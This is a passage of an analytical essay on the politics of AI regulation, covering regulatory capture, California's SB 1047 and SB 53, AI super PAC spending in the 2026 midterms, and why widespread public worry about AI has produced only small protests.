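Those who stand to lose include young workers in exposed occupations (who may already be losing jobs), people who live near data centres, and everyone who would die if the worst warnings came true. Many of these people also gain. A programmer who worries about being replaced may also use AI every day and own Nvidia shares through her pension, so she has less reason to join a campaign against AI than someone who only loses.

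### Why governments depend on business investment

AI companies would influence governments even if they never lobbied. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business has a "privileged position" in market democracies. A government can forbid a private company to do something, but it usually can't order it to build a factory or hire workers. Voters still blame the government when jobs disappear, so officials try to encourage companies to invest. The blog Think in the Morning describes the result as an indirect veto, because policies that threaten profits may lead to layoffs or a downturn. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's idea to Elon Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a huge factory.

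In January 2025, President Trump presented a plan at the White House for OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, and promised that it would create more than 100,000 jobs. If Trump ordered a halt, voters would see the cancelled building sites before the next election, but never the catastrophe that the halt had prevented. Each new data centre also makes a later halt more expensive, because more workers, lenders and local budgets come to depend on AI.

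A company's threat to invest elsewhere is only as strong as its alternatives. It can easily make towns compete for its investment, but would find it harder to leave the United States, where it has many of its customers, investors and engineers. If the main AI powers halted together, the company would have almost nowhere to go. Governments also accept economic losses when they consider the reason strong enough, as the US order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed. Businesses disagree too. For example, a manufacturer that competes with data centres for electricity may welcome limits on AI.

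### When large groups organise anyway

Large groups such as consumers, patients and retired people have often organised and won protections, sometimes against rich industries. Politicians and journalists may see their claims as more legitimate than those of a company defending its profits. People also act out of duty. Civil rights campaigners in the United States risked prison and violence for gains they would share with people who took no part.

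Olson could reply that duty is a selective incentive, because only people who fail to help feel guilty. But he declined to use moral motives to explain his own examples, since nobody can prove why a person acted. If every feeling of duty counts as a selective incentive, the theory fits whatever people do and predicts nothing. He accepted that his theory explains little about charities, religious groups or people who keep working for lost causes. Much of the campaigning about extinction is more like these than like a trade association.

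The long lists of signatures on the public statements about AI are weaker evidence against Olson's theory, because signing takes only a minute. Olson thought that people ignore demands on their time or money below a certain threshold, which is why many will vote for a party but never donate or volunteer. People who give up a well-paid job at an AI company to campaign against it are much harder to explain with his theory.

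The letter example also assumes that every letter has the same tiny effect, but a politician may ignore the first thousand letters on a subject and change position after the ten-thousandth. Early letters then make later ones more worthwhile, and a group that has been silent for years can grow quickly.

A larger group is also more likely to include someone rich or committed enough to pay the cost of starting a campaign. If one donor values a campaign's success at $1 billion, and $5 million would raise its chance of success by one percentage point, the donor's expected gain is $10 million. That donor has reason to pay the whole $5 million, even if millions of others contribute nothing.

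## How industry influences the rules and the elections

A company that expects to earn billions from AI has good reason to spend millions on politics, but the spending doesn't always change the result. Lobbyists sometimes give officials accurate and useful information, and donors often back candidates who would have won anyway.

### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), described it as an exchange. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, the industry can give politicians the votes and money they need. Members of the public rarely offer more than the industry does, because each of them has too little at stake.

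Stigler tested this idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Heavy trucks helped farmers but took business from the railways. States with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if legislators wanted to protect the roads. But so did states where many farmers owned trucks, and states where the railways mostly carried goods over distances too long for trucks to compete. The limits therefore seem to have been partly a bargain between farmers and railways, in which the railways did not always get the limits they wanted.

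*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) points out that capture need not be corrupt. It often works through expertise, the movement of people between companies and government, and influence over the agenda.

Regulators' dependence on industry expertise is a particular problem with frontier AI. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous an unreleased model is may have to ask the company that trained it, and the company can answer honestly while still choosing which tests to run. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) also describes "information capture", in which well-funded participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material.

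The movement of people between companies and government, known as the revolving door, can influence officials even when nobody asks them for a favour. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to offend it. An engineer who leaves such a company for a government job may bring its assumptions, but also knowledge the government badly needs.

Companies set the agenda when they influence which options officials consider. For example, if a committee spends a year on how developers should write safety reports and never considers a halt, nobody has to argue against one. AI companies can also influence research, since they fund academics, sponsor conferences and control much of the data and computing power that experiments need. A scientist who depends on their support may avoid awkward questions without being told to.

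### How to tell capture from persuasion

Industry influence on a law counts as capture only if the law is worse for the public as a result and legislators would not have chosen it without that influence. For example, a legislature might lower the maximum fine for a safety violation after AI companies ask it to. This would not be capture if the companies had shown that the higher fine would drive useful products off the market, because the public would gain from the change. Nor would it be capture if the legislators had planned to lower the fine anyway.

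Anyone who alleges regulatory capture has to show that industry caused a rule to differ from what the public interest required. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that it is not enough to show that the rule matches one group's preferences.

Both parts of the test are hard to apply to AI. People disagree about what the public interest requires. In Jones's model, a risk can be unacceptable under one set of assumptions and worth taking under another, so weak regulation may be a failure or a sensible choice. Causes are also harder to trace when the result is a missing rule, because few people hear of a bill that a legislator decided not to write.

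### Evidence from hearings and public comments

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way industry influences policy, 13 named advocacy, and ten named influence over academic research. The experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals too heavily over others. Interviews can show what well-informed people believe, but they can't establish that industry changed a particular law.

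Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for agenda-setting in six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme. Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American interests and values.

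The belief that nobody can stop AI is the one most relevant to a halt. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, mentioned the experts who wanted a pause and said "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared AI to a gold rush. Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, testified at the same hearing.

Leach has weaker evidence that these beliefs came from industry. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, although 21 people testified. Eight of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings worked for technology companies, and three of those eight ran start-ups and testified about faked election videos. Leach places Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus in both academia and industry. Including them would bring the number to ten, but both have called for strict regulation. The sixth hearing was devoted to insiders,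 including former OpenAI board member Helen Toner.

Industry witnesses did not always introduce these ideas at the hearings. Senator Cory Booker described AI as a genie out of its bottle two hearings before an Nvidia executive told senators that it was "already out of the bottle". The highest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, an academic. Senators may have picked up these ideas from industry before the hearings began, or they may share an old American faith in technology. Leach's method can't separate these explanations because it has no comparison group of senators who did not hear from industry.

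Federal agencies write many detailed rules and usually have to invite public comments first. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. After they removed duplicates, comments shorter than two pages, and some others, 2,664 comments remained, including 709 from businesses. They then used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

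Businesses cited less evidence in their comments to regulators than other groups did, which counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups cited their own work about as often.

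These results are evidence against only one form of capture in one channel. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies, so companies may leave the legal arguments to them. Counting citations also misses the information that gives developers their greatest advantage, because a company describing its own unreleased model has nothing to cite.

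Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments changed the rules, and the earlier studies they review disagree. Some find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. Others, which analyse large numbers of comments by computer, find at best a weak link between commenters' requests and the content of the rules. Individuals had sent about 80 percent of the short comments that Tran and colleagues removed. People who write comments in their spare time compete with companies that can pay staff to write them.

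Tran and colleagues add that companies often call for "evidence-based" policy but supply little evidence themselves, which suggests the calls may be a way to delay rules. If the risk is extinction, a demand for conclusive evidence could postpone a rule forever.

### California's SB 1047

The fight over California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to apply the test for capture. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks.

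AI companies were divided over the bill. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after legislators took its feedback into account, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

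In August 2024 legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and removed perjury charges for developers who lied in their safety filings. They also limited fines to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent, though a court could still order a company to stop a dangerous activity. Anthropic had asked them to drop the agency and to narrow the state's power to enforce the rules before any harm occurred. The limit on early fines matters more for extinction than for ordinary accidents, because nobody could impose a fine after an extinction.

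Both chambers passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53. Project Liberty, a technology policy group, noted that many in the industry had considered the vetoed bill's requirements onerous and infeasible.

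| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it before training begins | No requirement |
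| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

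SB 53 kept SB 1047's duties to disclose information but removed most of its duties to prevent harm. Its largest fine is $1 million, a weak deterrent for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in that amount in about 18 hours. Under SB 1047, a first fine could have reached $10 million even for the cheapest model the bill covered.

The companies that opposed SB 1047 got much of what they wanted, but it is uncertain whether they caused this. Some academics also opposed the bill, and experts whom Newsom asked for advice recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in a 2025 report. SB 53 contains all three. But Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, and SB 53 uses the same computing-power threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so his stated objection does not explain the differences between the bills. This is some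 evidence that the industry's complaints about cost mattered more than he said.

Neither bill would have halted frontier AI, and Wiener did not intend them to. The industry's influence over SB 1047 may help explain why California's rules are mild, but it can't explain why legislators started with a proposal so far short of a halt.

### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Some critics of regulation fear that large companies will use safety rules against small competitors. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that rules written for one technology tend to entrench established firms. He thinks general law, such as fraud, contract and compensation for harm, can usually deal with new technologies.

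Suppose a rule requires safety reports and audits that cost every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. The large company might welcome the rule, even if it made nobody safer, because it would burden smaller competitors more. Many opponents of SB 1047 accused the large AI companies of seeking this advantage.

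A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would spare the start-up most of this cost. The lobbying over SB 1047 is also evidence against the accusation. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed that bill, and they would have had little reason to do so if they had expected it to protect them from competition.

The companies that supported the bill could still have gained from it. Anthropic already had its own safety rules, so the bill would have cost it relatively little while forcing less careful rivals to adopt similar rules. Its support may have come from concern about safety, self-interest or both. A company may also oppose a law and later learn to benefit from it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology firms have often turned existing regulation to their advantage rather than seeking new barriers.

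The same paper notes that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, health care providers and other established groups. If these groups captured an AI regulator, they could reduce the use of AI. Capture therefore does not always favour AI companies, but it is a reason to design a regulator carefully.

Dickinson's alternative has a serious weakness in dealing with extinction risks, because general law relies heavily on compensation after the harm. The threat of having to pay compensation deters carelessness, but a developer can't pay more than it owns.

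### The two networks of AI super PACs

Companies and their investors can also try to influence who makes the laws. In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). One arm supports Democrats and another supports Republicans. It also has a non-profit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for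 Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

Public First, which wants stronger AI safeguards, received $1 million from Amodei, and its non-profit received an initial donation of $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred its donations from being used for elections. But if Anthropic pays for a group's other work, the group can use more of its other donors' money for elections.

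Sledge traces the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. The idea is to raise a very large sum of money, attack candidates who favour strict regulation, and reward friendly candidates in both parties.

According to CNBC, the two AI networks both accept some safeguards, such as protections for children online, and differ most over whether federal law should override state law. Neither campaigned for a halt. The largest sums that donors spent on AI in this election supported either light or stricter regulation, and voters who wanted development to stop had no comparable fund supporting their position.

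### What the networks spent and won

NDTV Profit carried Bloomberg's count of the results in *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, so its win rate is not evidence that it used its money better. If 42 of its 48 candidates each had a 95 percent chance of winning without help, and the other six each had a 30 percent chance, about 42 would have won on average even if the money had no effect. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that AI and crypto super PACs won every race that was never in doubt, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates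 who lost.

Reports of total spending differ widely, mainly because they count different things. By mid-August, for example, AI groups had raised $107 million but spent only about half of it on federal races (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

| Total | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending in the primaries | Sledge |
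| $55.5 million | AI groups' spending on federal races up to mid-August | Jenkins |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 seats in Congress over the whole campaign | Stan |
| At least $117 million | Leading the Future's $54 million plus Public First's own figure of $63 million | NDTV Profit |
| $250 million | AI and crypto super PACs together | White |

Fairshake spent $166 million of the $250 million, which leaves $84 million, close to the $79 million Stan reports for AI super PACs. The higher total of $117 million probably includes spending that a count of congressional seats leaves out. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported Wiener's campaign for Congress.

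The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had led the drafting of New York's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million, while the public radio station WYSU (2026) gives more than $23 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member.

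Leading the Future could claim Bores's defeat as a victory, but it gained little for its policies because the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher had also been the favourite and had benefited from a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bores lost even though AI groups spent almost twice as much to help him as to defeat him.

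The November general election also gives little support to the idea that AI money decides races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Some reports say just over $2 million because they count only one of the two. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's Republican arm also spent more than $500,000 on each of two other candidates, one in Montana and one in North Carolina, and both lost.

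These defeats do not prove that the money was useless or harmful. Republicans lost across the country, as the president's party usually does in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Graham might have lost by more without the advertisements.

The same caution applies to spending by the industry's opponents. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, and both lost, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported. One of them, the Republican in Montana, might have lost anyway in such a bad year for his party.

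### Whether money works best when few people are watching

Most voters in a general election choose by party, so advertisements can persuade few of them. In a primary, the candidates all belong to the same party, fewer people vote, and many voters know little about the candidates. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaigning persuades almost nobody in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures.

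Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

*Election results*, White's count from election night, reports that primary spending by AI and crypto groups had achieved its goal in 80 of 88 seats, failed outright in four and had mixed results in the other four. This success rate may overstate the groups' influence, because AI groups usually support incumbents, who rarely lose. More than a quarter of the primary money went to the losing side, so the groups seem to have lost money mainly in a few expensive contests.

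Money is most likely to decide a close race. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic member of Congress from North Carolina, against a progressive challenger in March. Bloomberg reported that she won narrowly, so the money could have decided the race. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) wrote in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed" to victory, which would mean she probably would have won without it.

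The Bores campaign suggests that very large spending can backfire by attracting attention. According to WYSU, the advertisements mainly raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, said the fight had made AI safety a salient issue. In an article republished by the advocacy group Encode, Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry group, dismissed this as spin after a defeat. Carson has an obvious interest in finding a benefit in a $15 million loss, but later events gave his claim some support. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million to Leading the Future, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

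A campaign against one candidate is also a warning to others. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the winning side would use its victories as a threat. If $8 million persuaded ten other legislators to drop their bills, the money would be well spent for Leading the Future, but election results would not show this effect. Researchers could look for it by checking whether, after Leading the Future began in August 2025, legislators who faced serious primary challengers sponsored fewer AI bills than those who did not.

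Some politicians supported AI regulation despite the threat. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won seats in Congress with support from Public First. Even Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be more afraid of voters than of the industry's spending.

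But voters can punish a member of Congress only for what they notice. Many more people heard about Bores than about the amendments to SB 1047, and federal AI bills contain definitions and exemptions that few voters will ever read. It also takes less influence to block or weaken a law than to pass one. So companies may gain more from lobbying over these details than from spending on a Senate race, even in a year when most voters are worried about AI.

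## Why widespread worry has produced small protests

Politicians have reason to fear worried voters only if the worry changes how people vote or what they do between elections. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but until autumn 2026 even the larger marches against it drew only a few hundred people.

### What people think and how much it matters to them

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

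In July 2023, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, commissioned that poll, so its wording may have encouraged that answer, but other polls have since found similar majorities. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May. Most people have probably wanted AI to go slower for years, so a change of opinion can't explain why protests grew only in 2026.

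AI's salience, the weight it has when people vote or act, rose. In May, AI was still not among Americans' 20 most important issues, according to Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, although it had been the fastest-rising issue in January. In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it, as NDTV Profit reported, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

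The 56 percent probably overstates how many people voted because of AI. A voter can call several issues crucial, and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the NBC question as being about data centres alone, which people oppose for many reasons, including some that have nothing to do with superintelligence. In March, 72 percent of those who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

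### How many people have protested

The table uses figures from Yeni Şafak for London, Financial Express (2026) for the San Francisco marches and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) for the October walkout. The March figure comes from the organiser.

| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| February | March in London | More than 300 |
| March | March in San Francisco | Nearly 200 |
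| July | March in San Francisco | About 400 |
| 20 October | "Freeze AI" walkout in about 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco |
| November | March in London | Hundreds |

News reports of the October walkout give no national total. If each of 50 sites drew two dozen people, about 1,200 took part. If each drew about 400, as the July march in San Francisco did, the total was 20,000. Fewer than 200 people joined the San Francisco march in March, which Michaël Trazzi, the former AI researcher who organised the city's marches, called the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

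On 18 October 2025, more than 7 million Americans joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in over 2,700 places, according to The Nation's *Views From the “No Kings” Protests* (2025). Love B. Scott's *Millions Join “No Kings” Protests Across the U.S* attributes a figure of nearly 7 million to the organisers, who had an interest in a high count. Even if the true number was half that, the protests were about 175 times the size of a 20,000-person walkout. "No Kings" was one of the largest one-day protests in American history, so protests for almost any other cause look small beside it, but its turnout shows that Americans have not simply stopped protesting.

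Most people who agree with a protest stay at home even when it succeeds. The sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema (1987) studied a Dutch town before a huge demonstration in The Hague in 1983 against new nuclear missiles. About 75% of residents sympathised with the protesters, about 10% intended to go, and 4% went. If Americans who think AI is developing too fast marched at the same rate as the town's sympathisers, about 9 million would turn out.

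### From worry to action

A worried person is more likely to protest if they feel personally at risk, know whom to blame, think protest can work, are invited, and expect others to come. The evidence on AI is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

**Feeling at risk.** In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of those with jobs were concerned that it might make their own obsolete. These answers can be consistent, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would still keep theirs. The share of workers concerned about their own jobs was up from 21 percent a year earlier.

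In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang used three survey experiments to test whether telling American workers about the present and future effects of automation changes what they want from government. The information convinced them that automation threatens American jobs. But it did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for automation, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). People who blamed immigration and trade for job losses continued to do so, Axios reported in *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

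Anil Menon and Zhang then tested whether an imminent threat would have more effect than a distant one. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with each group given a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

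The results, published in *The Journal of Politics*, were mostly null. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the three forecasts together raised worry modestly but hardly changed support for the policies. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. The three forecasts may still have had almost equal effects, so this doesn't establish that a distant threat frightens people more than a near one. With about 610 people in each group, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance, so the study may also have missed small effects on policy views.

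Another experiment, with about 4,300 US workers, found the opposite. Fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, and more of them planned to join a union, according to Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023). *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* found little alarm among workers in general, but those who were concerned favoured slowing innovation and did not clearly want more compensation. Zhang's first experiments asked about welfare, trade and immigration, so they could have missed a demand to slow the technology itself. Menon and Zhang asked about limits on automation and found no meaningful change.

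In all of these experiments, people answered a survey shortly after reading a few paragraphs. The results are good evidence that one more expert warning will not lead people to protest, but much weaker evidence about the effect of seeing colleagues lose their jobs.

Using AI may also reassure people. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age, in which trying generative AI improved participants' view of it and did not make them feel more at risk. This effect has not been enough to win over the American public. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37 to 51 percent between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

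**Knowing whom to blame.** *Misattributed blame* argues that workers threatened by automation often blame foreign competition instead. An assembly-line robot has no famous owner, and installing it may look like one more cost saving. With AI, few Americans lack someone to blame, because there are well-known companies and chief executives who have publicly predicted job losses. In May 2026, 78 percent of Americans told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to replace workers, and the same share said the companies were trying to gain power. Many of the same people must also have credited the companies with good aims, since 71 percent said they were trying to advance science and medicine.

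**Doubt that protest can work** is probably a much greater obstacle. In early 2026, 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). But in CBS News polling, about two-thirds doubted that the government would ever ensure AI is used appropriately, and 63 percent of voters lacked faith in its ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told the Associated Press: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

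Many people think that nobody can control AI. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, concluded from his polling in 2024 that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option" (TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*). The belief has some basis in the rivalry between companies and states, but it is also partly self-fulfilling, because people who think a halt is impossible don't campaign for one, and politicians then see no demand for it.

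The belief weakens when someone describes a way to stop. In the same poll, 50 percent of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and tests that would prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23 percent wanted it to build such systems as fast as possible. The institute wrote the question, and respondents could choose the first option without considering how China would react. Still, half accepted a policy that many senators at the 2023 hearings had treated as out of the question. Campaigners have noticed the problem, and a sign at the July march read "AI is not inevitable".

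**Receiving an invitation.** In American survey data, Alan Schussman and Sarah Soule (2005) found that being asked to protest was the strongest predictor of doing so. Organisers tend to ask people who already look willing, which inflates the apparent effect, but people need to hear of a protest before they can attend it. The groups that organised the early AI marches had few members to invite. Unions, churches and environmental groups have millions of members, but most of these organisations had other priorities.

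This changed in August 2026, when climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched a non-profit called Irreplaceable. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and the consumer group Public Citizen. In Boston, the president of the state's largest teachers' union spoke at the October walkout, according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). If these organisations seriously ask their members to come, future crowds could be much larger even if nobody becomes more worried.

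### Why one person can decide the size of a crowd

The last step, expecting others to come, can make turnout very hard to predict. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person joins only after a certain number of others have, and that number is the person's threshold.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

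If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters. The riot would shrink from 100 people to one, even though the crowd's average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51 and a pollster would find the two crowds almost identical.

The same result also appears when the thresholds are less neatly arranged, such as in a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is 12, the protest stops at about four people, but if it is 13, everyone eventually joins. The wider spread produces a few more people willing to start, just enough to bring in the larger number with higher thresholds.

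In this model, a small march is weak evidence that people don't care, because there may be thousands who would join a crowd of 10,000 and hardly any who would join one of 200. Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, presumably needs almost nobody else to be protesting before he will. Organisers can sometimes bridge the gap between small and large crowds with little effort, for instance by persuading a few hundred union members to promise in advance to come.

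Spreading protesters out can also make a protest look smaller. A thousand people in one square look like a movement, but 20 in each of 50 cities may persuade passers-by that hardly anyone agrees with them. Irreplaceable's walkout was spread out, which put it near more people but made it look smaller.

But expecting a larger crowd can also discourage people from joining. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many other students planned to go. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to march. They may have chosen to free-ride because the protest did not seem to need them. Granovetter's model fits best where large numbers make protesters safer or their cause more respectable. Someone who already feels safe and wants only to add pressure may stay at home once a good turnout seems certain.

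### Hidden preferences and sudden movements

The economist Timur Kuran added that people may hide what they want. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he tried to explain why almost nobody had foreseen the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe. Many East Germans disliked their government but pretended to support it, because dissent was dangerous. Since people saw only each other's public support, even those who hated the regime underestimated how many agreed with them.

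When some people protested in Leipzig and the state did not crush them, others could more safely show their real opinions. The Leipzig crowds grew from thousands in September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In a survey four months later, 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 percent said they had expected it a year earlier.

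Americans who think AI is moving too fast have little reason to hide it. Polls have shown for years that most Americans agree with them, and they don't risk prison by criticising OpenAI. Kuran's argument about people hiding their opinions applies better to those who could lose money or a career by speaking out, such as AI company employees, academics who depend on company grants, and office workers whose managers want to see enthusiasm for AI.

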